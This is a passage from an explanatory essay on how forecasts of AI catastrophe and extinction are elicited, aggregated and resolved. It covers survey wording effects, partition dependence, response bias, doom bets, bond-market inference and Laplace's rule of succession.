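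But the experiment changed both the format and the examples at once. Another reader thought the examples mattered more and proposed a test. One group would see rare events expressed as percentages, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The other would see common events expressed as odds, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. If the examples were responsible, the first group would give lower estimates of extinction even though it answered in percentages.

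It is also unclear how far the result applies to experts. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the experts' answers fell by a factor of only 1,000, a 2% risk would become 1 in 50,000.

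AI Impacts doubts that the result undermines its own survey. It knows of only one such experiment, and even if the effect is real, odds may be no more reliable than percentages. It also points out that researchers who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines give similar or somewhat higher risks than those who haven't. One would expect them to give lower risks if familiarity with rare events sharply reduced people's estimates. This is reasonable evidence against a million-fold error among researchers, but it doesn't rule out a tenfold one. Karger himself says that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low.

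AI researchers' forecasts change with the format of the question. In 2023, AI Impacts asked half of its respondents how likely machines were to outperform humans at every task within a given number of years, and asked the other half how many years it would take for that probability to reach a given level. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 17.

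The wording of the extinction question mattered too. AI Impacts randomly gave each researcher one of three versions:

| Cause of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

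A disaster caused by people's inability to control advanced AI is also a disaster caused by AI advances, so the first can't be more likely than the second. Yet researchers who read the narrower wording gave higher answers on average. The difference between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the medians differed in the same direction in 2022. Perhaps naming a specific cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

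Answering in whole percentages can also distort the average when people's estimates are very low. Suppose 100 people all believe the chance of extinction is 0.01%. If 90 write 0% and ten write 1%, the mean is 0.1%, ten times higher than anybody believes. AI Impacts accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% might stand for tiny fractions, but argues that this can't explain a median of 5%, because somebody who believes 0.0001% and wants a whole number would write 0% or 1%.

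That deals with rounding, but not with people who have no definite number in mind. Someone who believes only that extinction is "possible but very unlikely" might write 5% on one form and 1 in a million on another, and consider both answers honest.

### Dividing 100 points

Some surveys ask people to divide their probability among several boxes. *Partition dependence* is the tendency to spread probability over whatever boxes the survey offers. People seem to start near an equal share for each box and then adjust too little. A simple model is

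stated probability = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × b,

where n is the number of boxes, b is what the person would otherwise believe and w is the pull towards equal shares. With five boxes, an equal share is 20%. Somebody who would otherwise give the worst box 2%, but is pulled halfway towards an equal share, would state 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts from September to November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's. For each risk in their area of expertise, the participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Assuming nobody took further steps to reduce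 AI risks, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

The experts didn't simply divide their points equally, which would have put every risk at 20%. "False or misleading information", for example, got 12.8%. When the experts assumed pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, their figure for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%. Even then, all 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, including exposure to toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups than for others. A bias towards 20% could explain why none of the estimates were lower.

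The study can't show how much the boxes affected the forecasts, because everyone saw the same five. A proper test would split the catastrophic box in two for some experts, perhaps at 100 million deaths. If those experts gave the two new boxes more points in total than the other experts gave the original one, the boxes would be affecting the forecast.

AI Impacts asked researchers directly about extinction or disempowerment, and also asked them to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run outcome from human-level AI, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" a mean of 9%, below the 14.4% to 19.4% they gave when asked directly. Partition dependence would predict this gap, because a direct question has only two implicit options, yes and no, which pulls answers towards 50%. The wordings differ too much for this to be a clean test, but it suggests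 that a plain yes-or-no question might have produced even higher numbers from the Delphi experts.

The definition of "catastrophic" probably did more to raise them. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, has published the full scale, which describes each level for ten types of harm. More than a million deaths counts as catastrophic, but so does a loss of $100 billion, a "total surveillance state" or a global breakdown of trust. The experts had to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, so a risk could be catastrophic without killing anybody. LEAP's experts gave only a 0.3% chance to an AI catastrophe by 2030, defined as one that kills more than 800 million people. Most of that difference may come from the definitions.

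LEAP's question about a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, is a closer match. Its experts gave a 62% chance of such a disaster by 2050, and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 if it came at all, which implies a chance of roughly 16% by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance by 2030 of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, even though their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. They could also count harms such as the loss of privacy or democracy, which may explain the difference, but the boxes or the choice of experts could also explain it.

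Adding these risks together would be a mistake. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading because catastrophes are probably correlated and the study included no question about the combined chance. The categories also overlap. An AI system that helped somebody make a bioweapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

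### Who answers

Saeri and colleagues could track 826 of their Delphi invitations, and 163 of those people (20%) took part. Other participants nominated themselves through a public form or came through professional networks. The team acknowledges that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be unusually worried, and that having them rate only the risks they specialise in may have added to this effect. The participants' answers are therefore not a fair sample of what people in AI think.

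A low response rate makes a large bias possible but doesn't prove there is one. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 85% of researchers didn't answer, and those who did gave a mean of 16.2% on the general question. If the nonrespondents would have given a mean of 2%, the mean for everyone would have been 0.15 × 16.2% + 0.85 × 2% = 4.1%. Such a large gap between the two groups seems unlikely, since respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as the rest.

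Some of the known response biases would lower the risk estimate rather than raise it. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did gave higher risks. Women also responded less often and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited.

The 2022 tournament had a different selection problem. About 42% of its experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement treat existential risk as a priority, so the experts' ties to it may partly explain why they were more worried.

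People who choose to attend a talk about extinction can give much higher probabilities than AI researchers do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book event on 11 March 2026. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after the talk. Before the talk, their mean probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' mean.

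The question came from AI Impacts' survey, but with the added assumption that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", so the answers are conditional forecasts. Respondents had to choose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", and Kestin and Soares calculated the mean from the midpoints. Someone who thought the risk was one in a million therefore counted as 2.5%.

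The 50.5% is hard to interpret because the audience spread its answers across the seven ranges about as evenly as random guessers would have. If equal numbers of people had chosen each range, the mean would have been exactly 50%, and 57% of them would have put the risk at 40% or higher, the same share as in the real audience. But these people weren't guessing at random, because 61% of them chose the same range again after the talk, whereas random choices would have matched about 14% of the time.

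Their answers also depended on when the survey took place. After an hour of talk and discussion, the mean was 56.9%, six percentage points higher than before. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and the rest didn't change them. Some of the overall increase could be due to social pressure after listening to the speaker.

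### Combining the answers

After collecting the forecasts, somebody has to combine them into a single number. If five forecasters give 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 80%, the mean is 21.2% and the median is 5%.

A third option is the *geometric mean of odds*. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For these forecasters, the odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 4. Their product is about 0.00000053, and its fifth root is 0.0556. Converting that back to a probability gives 0.0556/1.0556, or 5.3%.

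Here the geometric mean happens to fall close to the median, but the three methods react differently when one forecaster changes their mind:

| Change to the five answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 5% | 5.3% |
| The lowest answer falls from 0.1% to 0.0001% | 21.2% | 5% | 1.4% |
| The lowest answer falls to 0% | 21.2% | 5% | 0% |
| The highest answer rises from 80% to 99% | 25.0% | 5% | 9.6% |

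The mean depends heavily on the highest forecast and is almost the same whether the lowest is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Using it makes sense if you think one of the five forecasters is right and have no idea which. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest forecasts are. The geometric mean depends on both extremes, but a single forecast of 0% makes it 0% regardless of the others, so anyone who uses it has to decide how to handle zeros.

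The choice of average affects real estimates. In a discussion of nuclear risk that Jhrosenberg posted, a colleague agreed that using a geometric mean instead of an ordinary one would lower his probability of nuclear war. Published AI forecasts also use different averages. LEAP's headline figures are medians, while the Delphi study's are means. The AI researchers' 5% and the Harvard audience's 50.5% differ partly because one is a median and the other a mean, though the audience's median was also far higher than 5%.

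### Repeating the number

The way a forecast is reported can also change what it appears to mean. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* presents its answers about extinction or disempowerment under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", and AI Impacts has since warned that this simplification can mislead. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the Delphi study, leads with the finding that 18 of 24 risk areas "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. But according to a footnote in the full paper, the figures summarise expert belief and are not calibrated frequencies.

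People can confuse extinction from any cause with extinction from AI even when discussing their own research. In his interview, Karger correctly gives the tournament's forecasts of extinction from any cause as 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. Later he says he thinks those same numbers were the forecasts for AI alone. Saeri and colleagues put the tournament's figure for extinction from AI at roughly 3%.

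The Forecasting Research Institute changed the meaning of Dario Amodei's 25% even more. He gave it as the chance that things go "really, really badly", but the institute kept the same percentage for human extinction within a few decades. If Amodei thought there was a one-in-five chance that things going that badly would mean extinction, his figure for extinction would be 5%.

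## Why do these questions resolve late or never, and can betting help?

Nobody can score a forecast until its question resolves. Questions about AI catastrophe can take most of a century to resolve, and some can't resolve at all.

### Questions that outlast their forecasters

LEAP's longest forecasts of AI catastrophe run to 2100. A panelist who was 40 in 2026 would have to live to 114 to see them resolve.

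Extinction questions have a worse problem, because in practice they can only resolve as "no". For example, Metaculus asks, "Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?" If that happens, the survivors are unlikely to be able to count the population and resolve the question. This breaks the scoring rules described in section 1, which reward honesty because a forecaster who understates a risk gets a bad score when the event happens. If forecasters are scored only when the event has *not* happened, the Brier score is always q², where q is the stated probability, so they get the best score by answering 0%, whatever they believe.

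A "no" also takes longer to arrive than a "yes" and carries less information. LEAP's question about AI catastrophe by 2050 could resolve as "yes" as soon as enough people had died, but it can't resolve as "no" until the deadline. Suppose someone trusts two forecasters equally, one who gives the catastrophe a 2% chance and one who gives it 10%. If it doesn't happen, Bayes' rule (the standard way to update a belief on evidence) weights each forecaster by the probability they gave to that result. After more than twenty years, trust in the more optimistic forecaster rises only from 50% to 0.98/(0.98 + 0.90), or about 52%.

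Even when many people survive a catastrophe, they may disagree about what caused it. LEAP's question covers only catastrophes "directly caused by AI", but if terrorists consulted a chatbot before starting a pandemic that killed a billion people, investigators might never establish whether it gave them decisive help or only information they could have found in a library.

LEAP's much simpler question about governments restricting the initial release of an AI system has already needed a ruling. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models. A gradual loss of control could be harder to rule on, since it might not involve a public order or have a clear date.

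Forecasters can use other people's measurements to resolve questions about some gradual changes. LEAP's question about democracies sliding into authoritarianism relies on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which classifies each country. A question about AI takeover would need a similar index of how much control humanity still had, compiled by people who were themselves free of AI influence.

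Conditional forecasts go unscored when the condition isn't met. At most one of LEAP's two scenarios, slow and rapid AI progress, can happen, so at least half of the forecasts conditional on them will never be scored. On Metaculus, will_aldred asked in July 2024, "Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?", and the site scheduled the resolution for 1 January 2036. That date works only if AGI arrives by the start of 2031. Metaculus will have to postpone the resolution if AGI comes later, and if it never comes, the site can only annul the question, which means cancelling it without scoring anybody.

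Another Metaculus question asks when the last human will die if an AI catastrophe wipes out humanity before 2300. The combined estimate of the 71 people who had answered it was February 2046. Nobody will ever be able to record the correct date, because the question lapses if humanity survives and only has an answer once everyone is dead.

### Contracts on the end of the world

Betting seems to avoid the wait for an outcome, because a market gives a price today. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If a contract sells for 30 cents, people read the price as a 30% chance, since anyone who thought the event more likely would expect to profit by buying.

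A contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct is worthless to whoever holds it when that happens. iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* explains that the bet is part of the world, so it ends when the world does. A trader might still buy the contract hoping to sell it for more after some frightening news, but that is a bet on other traders' opinions, and somebody always ends up holding a contract that never pays. The price could therefore stay near zero even if every trader thought extinction was likely.

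The opposite contract pays $1 if humanity survives, so its holder can collect, but has to wait. At 4% interest, $1 due in four years is worth 1/1.04⁴, or about $0.855, today, because 85.5 cents in a savings account would grow to $1 by then. Even a trader who is certain of survival shouldn't pay more than that. If people read the remaining 14.5 cents as the chance of doom, they can get 14.5% from a market where nobody believes in doom. Traders who think that figure is absurd have little reason to correct it, because buying the contract at 85.5 cents earns them only what the bank would pay.

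At a 4% interest rate, a certain $1 paid in 2100, about 74 years away, is worth only 5.5 cents today. If traders thought there was a 25% chance of doom, the contract would be worth 4.1 cents. Raising the interest rate to 4.1% would lower the price by as much as if traders added a 7% chance of doom. Nobody knows the average interest rate for the rest of the century to within a tenth of a percentage point, so the price is almost useless for measuring the risk of extinction.

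A platform could remove most of this distortion by paying the market rate of interest on the money traders have tied up. A safe contract would then sell for close to $1. But the extinction contract would still be worthless to its final holder, so people who expected doom would have no reason to trade against the optimists.

The best-known forecasting sites don't work like financial markets. Metaculus has no trading, so its 2% for extinction after AGI is a combined forecast, not a price. Manifold Markets uses play money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who study what asset prices imply about AI, say that the logic of efficient markets "simply does not hold" on either site, because nobody can get rich by correcting a mistake. Traders using play money also still have a reason to avoid long-term questions, since they could use the same points on questions that resolve next month.

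### Paying the pessimist first

Someone who expects the world to end can still benefit from a bet if they are paid up front. Econlib (2012) described a contract in which the optimist pays the pessimist $1 now, and if the world survives, the pessimist repays it with the normal rate of return and a little extra.

Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan made a bet of this kind in January 2017 (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if "nonaligned AI" has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the terms, the world has not ended if there are "still biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth", so Caplan would win even after a catastrophe that killed 90% of people.

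The bettors also had to deal with attribution. Caplan wins if a person who controls an AI uses it to end the world deliberately and in a specific way, although he would be dead and couldn't benefit from winning. He does not win if somebody builds an AI and lets it loose. If it is unclear whether the world has ended, a third party acceptable to both bettors decides, mainly by considering what has happened to the resources that humanity could have used in space.

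To see what a fair repayment would be, let i be the yearly interest rate, n the number of years and p the chance of doom in that time. The optimist could have earned (1 + i)ⁿ on each dollar elsewhere. A repayment of R arrives only if the world survives, so its expected value is (1 − p)R. Setting the two equal gives

R = (1 + i)ⁿ / (1 − p).

With 4% interest and a ten-year bet, the repayments are:

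| Chance of doom within ten years | Fair repayment on $1 | Equivalent yearly interest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.48 | 4.0% |
| 1% | $1.50 | 4.1% |
| 10% | $1.64 | 5.1% |
| 25% | $1.97 | 7.0% |
| 50% | $2.96 | 11.5% |

If the optimist thinks extinction is impossible and the pessimist gives it a 10% chance, both would find any repayment between $1.48 and $1.64 attractive. A market in these bets could in principle reveal what people believe. But even a 10% chance of extinction within a decade adds only about 1.1 percentage points to the interest rate. LEAP's 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 would add less than a tenth of a point, even if every such catastrophe killed the lender and the borrower.

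Ordinary default risk can easily hide an effect of that size. A lender who thinks doom is impossible, but sees a 10% chance that the borrower will go bankrupt, forget or refuse to pay, will also ask for $1.64. The prepaid bet itself makes default more likely, because the pessimist gains very little unless he spends the money before the predicted catastrophe, and then he may not have enough left to repay the optimist.

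Security against default would help, but it also makes the bet unnecessary. As iter.ca points out, paying $100 now for $200 in ten years is the same as a loan at 7.18% a year with all the interest deferred. Some lenders already offer loans that are repaid entirely at the end, usually secured against land. A landowner who expects doom could take out one of these instead of finding someone to bet against.

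Caplan treats his bet with Yudkowsky as mainly a bet on interest rates. Doubling money in 13 years requires a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation, so he comes out ahead if safe investments pay less than that and the world is still here. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how this differed from any other loan.

It is therefore hard to infer Yudkowsky's p(doom) from the bet. If he could otherwise have borrowed at 4% after inflation, the bet favoured him financially only if he put the chance of doom by 2030 above 17%. At 2%, the threshold is 35%. Yudkowsky also said in the comments that the bet did not "necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his, so Yudkowsky wanted Caplan's luck on the side of the world surviving.

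In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet with the same deadline. He paid Greg Colbourn $250, and Colbourn owes him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030. Because the money doubles in less than four years, Colbourn is paying at least 19% a year after inflation. If he could have borrowed at 4%, the bet makes financial sense for him only if he puts the chance of doom by 2030 above about 40%. He may have other reasons to bet, such as showing publicly how seriously he takes the danger.

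Caplan adds that he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years, though he thinks they "obviously" would if they took their own view seriously. This is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain of doom by 2030, but it is much weaker against someone like Hubinger. A 10% risk over ten years justifies paying only 1.1 points of extra interest, and ordinary personal loans can easily cost more than that. By their own estimate, such a person also has a 90% chance of having to repay the debt.

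Neither bet can distinguish doom from extreme abundance. If AI makes everybody so rich that $200 no longer matters, the pessimist has again spent the money when it was useful and lost nothing that he cares about. Caplan also has a $5,000 bet with Holden Karnofsky, who has written about AI's potential to transform the economy, on whether AI will bring drastic change of either kind by the end of 2044. Under the terms given in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it plausible that the change has happened. This makes Caplan the judge, which works only if Karnofsky trusts him to rule fairly even though he would owe the money.

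### Does the bond market expect doom?

Since a prepaid bet is a loan, the market for loans might already contain a forecast. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in January 2023. People would have little reason to save if they expected either to die soon or to become very rich because of AI. They would lend less and borrow more, which should raise real (after-inflation) interest rates.

Economists often write the relationship as

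r = ρ + σg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future (including the chance that they won't be alive), g is economic growth and σ measures how strongly they want to even out their spending over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, raising growth from 2% to 30% a year would raise the interest rate from 3% to 31%.

Extinction risk raises interest rates through ρ. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance of extinction next year, and your income will stay the same if you survive. If you borrow $10 at no interest, you will repay $5 on average. Borrowing stays attractive until the interest rate reaches 100%, when you would owe $20 if you survive and so repay $10 on average. When the risk is small, each 1% yearly chance of extinction adds roughly one percentage point to the rate.

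Chow and colleagues then put published AI forecasts into a fuller version of the model. They assumed a yearly chance of transformative AI that rose from 2% before 2030 to 4% by the late 2030s. They also assumed that its arrival would bring a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance that growth would jump from 1.8% to 30% a year. The model gave a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI was impossible. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027 would have added 13 percentage points.

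The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. The researchers concluded that either investors did not expect transformative AI soon or the market was badly wrong. If it was wrong, investors could make a lot of money by betting that rates would rise. The researchers estimated that about $1 trillion was at stake in US government bonds alone. Paul Christiano had said publicly that he was betting, or had at some point bet, against 30-year government bonds.

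Even if the argument is right, it doesn't produce a p(doom), because the model's interest rate depends mainly on when transformative AI arrives and hardly at all on whether it kills everyone. When the researchers raised the chance that transformative AI would cause extinction from 0% to 100%, the rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Other influences also have large effects. The 30-year real rate rose by two percentage points during 2022, which the researchers thought was likely due to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central bank policy. That rise is about twice the effect of the yearly risk implied by Hubinger's minimum.

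Fear of an AI catastrophe that left most people alive might instead lower interest rates, because people tend to save more when they fear a disaster they expect to survive. If investors became more worried about both extinction and a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, the two effects on rates could partly cancel out.

### Who would correct the price?

Markets are usually hard to beat because people who spot a wrong price can make money by trading on it. That incentive is weak for bets on human extinction. Suppose an investor correctly foresees extinction in ten years and bets that interest rates will rise. She benefits only if other people become frightened, and rates rise, while she still has time to spend the profit.

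Chow and colleagues accept that the market might never correct itself if AI killed everyone overnight, but they argue that an investor who expects this should still borrow and spend now, whether or not anyone else ever agrees with her. Her spending alone, though, is far too small to move interest rates. Millions of ordinary savers would have to change their behaviour, so a low rate may show only that most people with pensions and mortgages don't expect AI to change their lives.

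A reader made a related objection in a comment on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish. If the world were obviously about to end, some financial advisers would tell their clients to stop saving. But no analyst gets paid to find out whether the chance is 1% or 10%, which is the difference that forecasters argue about.

The evidence that interest rates reflect people's expectations is better for growth than for extinction. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, used inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries, and found that higher growth expectations go with higher long-term real rates. For extinction, they had to rely on how individuals respond to the risk of their own death. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS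 treatment raised life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These results support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show that bond traders can price the risk of human extinction.

### Bond yields around AI releases

A newer approach is to study how bonds react to news about AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined the yields on US government bonds (the yearly return to someone buying at today's price) around 30 major AI release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Under the simple theory, yields should have risen if AI progress made investors expect doom or abundance. Instead they fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

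The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI sooner. It did not depend on any two or three releases, and changes of that size were unusual around randomly chosen dates. In the researchers' simplest model, the average release lowered either expected yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad, by 0.098 percentage points. It would be odd for investors to conclude from a powerful new model that AI was less likely to transform the world.

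Andrews and Farboodi consider other explanations for falling yields. Most of the gains from AI might go to wealthy people who save a lot and want somewhere safe to put the money. AI might also improve the government's finances, which would make its bonds safer and lower the yield investors demand. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also question whether falling yields mean investors have become gloomier about growth. In these accounts, yields can fall while expectations for AI rise, so the direction of the change doesn't show what investors think.

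The result also depends on which releases count. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) added more open models, which anyone can download and modify, bringing the total to 47 models. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the release of closed models and rose by about the same amount around the release of open ones. The combined effect was close to zero. It is hard to see why the licence should matter so much if the market were responding to AI progress in general. However, Björkegren notes that the two kinds of model might spread their benefits differently, or that their release dates might coincide with other news.

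Björkegren also adds up what an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's results would imply for 2023 and 2024. If the results reflect changes in the yearly chance of "bliss or doom", the releases would together have lowered that chance by three percentage points. Investors must then have started with a yearly chance of at least 3%, which is hard to reconcile with Chow and colleagues' finding that the market hardly expected transformative AI at all.

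Andrews and Farboodi describe a way to test whether changes in the chance of doom or abundance move bond prices. If money becomes useless in 2050, so does every bond that pays out that year. A higher chance of this should therefore lower the prices of all those bonds by the same percentage. In Björkegren's data, the prices of inflation-protected government bonds moved less than those of ordinary ones, so at least part of the movement came from something else, such as changing expectations of inflation.

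## What base rate fits an event that has never happened?

Bond prices don't give a usable probability of AI catastrophe, so forecasters need another starting point. They would normally use a base rate, but there have been no AI catastrophes, so the base rate is zero, which can't be the right estimate. Before September 1908 nobody had died in the crash of a powered aeroplane, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that nobody ever would.

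Evidence also can't change a forecast of exactly 0%, because Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability by the strength of the new evidence, and zero times any number is zero.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out an alternative in the 18th century, now called the *rule of succession*. He started by assuming that the chance of the event in each trial was equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, then updated on the results of past trials.

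We can picture the event's unknown probability, p, as the position of a mark placed at random on a line from 0 to 1. Each trial adds another random point, and the event happens if that point lands to the left of the mark, which it does with probability p. If n trials pass without the event, the mark is the leftmost of n + 1 points. Another m trials will pass without it only if the mark is still the leftmost of all n + m + 1 points.

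Every point is equally likely to be the leftmost, so the mark has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being leftmost after n trials and a 1/(n + m + 1) chance of being leftmost at the end. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the event stays away, given that it has stayed away so far. The chance that it happens at least once in the next m trials is therefore

1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) = m/(n + m + 1).

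For example, if a new bus has run for 18 days without breaking down, the chance that it breaks down tomorrow is 1/20, or 5%.

The *rule of three* gives an upper limit instead of a single estimate. If the yearly chance of an event is p, the chance of n years in a row without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so statisticians treat 3/n as the 95% upper limit on the rate. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a bad reaction, the upper limit on the reaction rate is 3/1,500, or 1 in 500.

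AI research has gone about 70 years without a catastrophe, which puts the upper limit on the yearly chance of one at around 4%. Hubinger's minimum for extinction works out at about 1% a year, well below that limit. Even if the chance of catastrophe had been 1% each year, there would have been a 49% chance of going 70 years without one.

### When to start counting

Laplace's rule needs a number of trials, and the answer depends almost entirely on which years count:

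| Years without the event | Next year | Next 10 years | Next 74 years (to 2100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens* | 0.0003% | 0.003% | 0.025% |
| 70 years of AI research | 1.4% | 12% | 51% |
| 0 years of AI beyond human ability | 50% | 91% | 99% |

The top row is hard to defend as a forecast of AI catastrophe because AI did not exist for more than 99.9% of the period the row covers, and years without AI can't show how dangerous AI is.

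The 70-year count has a milder form of the same problem. For decades AI programs played draughts and proved theorems, and they couldn't have killed a tenth of humanity however badly they went wrong. Counting only the last few years raises the estimate.

But the 12% may also be too high, because Laplace's starting assumption is extremely pessimistic here. With no record at all, his rule gives the event a 50% chance in the first year. Nobody in 1956 had reason to think there was an even chance that AI would kill hundreds of millions of people by 1957. A more general version of the rule replaces the 1 in the formula with a number b, which makes the first-year chance 1/(1 + b):

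| Chance assumed for the first year | Chance for a decade, before any record | Chance for a decade, after 70 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.99% | 0.93% |

In the bottom row, 70 years without a catastrophe hardly change the estimate, because someone who already thought a catastrophe unlikely would have expected none in that time.

With zero years of experience, the result depends entirely on the assumptions, including the unit of time. Counting in years gives a 50% chance of catastrophe in the first year of AI beyond human ability. Counting in months gives 12/13, or 92%, for the same year, and counting in decades gives 50% for the first ten years. There is no natural unit, so this row is best read as reflecting ignorance. It is also unclear when the count should begin, since AI already surpasses people at some tasks and not at others.

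Laplace knew that his rule was only for people with no other information. He used it to estimate the chance that the sun would rise tomorrow, then added that the chance was far higher for anyone who understood what causes days and seasons. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, also call their use of the rule naive. They count the past 10,000 years as 100 centuries without human extinction, which gives about a 1% chance of extinction in the next century, and offer this as a rough upper limit for natural extinction. They think human activity, including AI, is by far the more likely cause.

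### Natural extinction

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates natural risk much more carefully. It assumes a constant extinction rate μ, so that the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), and calculates which rates would make humanity's survival so far implausible. If the risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, a species would have about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten.

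| Record of survival | Yearly chance almost certainly below | Yearly chance probably below |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, fossils from Ethiopia) | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| 315,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, fossils from Morocco) | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

This method even covers natural dangers nobody has thought of, because our ancestors had to survive those too. The bounds also fit other evidence. Fossils suggest that no more than about 1.8 per million mammal species go extinct each year, and there have been only 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may happen as often as every 17,000 years, but most of them probably wouldn't kill everyone. Human communities in South Africa did well before and after the Toba eruption 74,000 years ago, the most severe of the past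 2 million years.

At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of natural extinction by 2100 is below 0.1%. The superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%. If the bound on natural extinction is right, more than nine-tenths of their figure must come from dangers that people have created or made worse.

The bound doesn't show how much of that comes from AI. It applies only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say there is no similar guarantee for risks our ancestors did not face. They give the example of the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If a nuclear war had even a one in a thousand chance of causing extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their most cautious bound.

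### Wars, inventions and prophecies

Wars and pandemics are a better match for AI catastrophe, which requires only a tenth of humanity to die. By some estimates, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the people alive. Both took decades, so it's unclear whether either would meet a five-year limit. If both count, there have been two such disasters in about 1,000 years, which implies a 14% chance of another by 2100. If neither counts, Laplace's rule gives a 7% chance. LEAP's experts put the chance of a disaster of that size from any cause at 10%.

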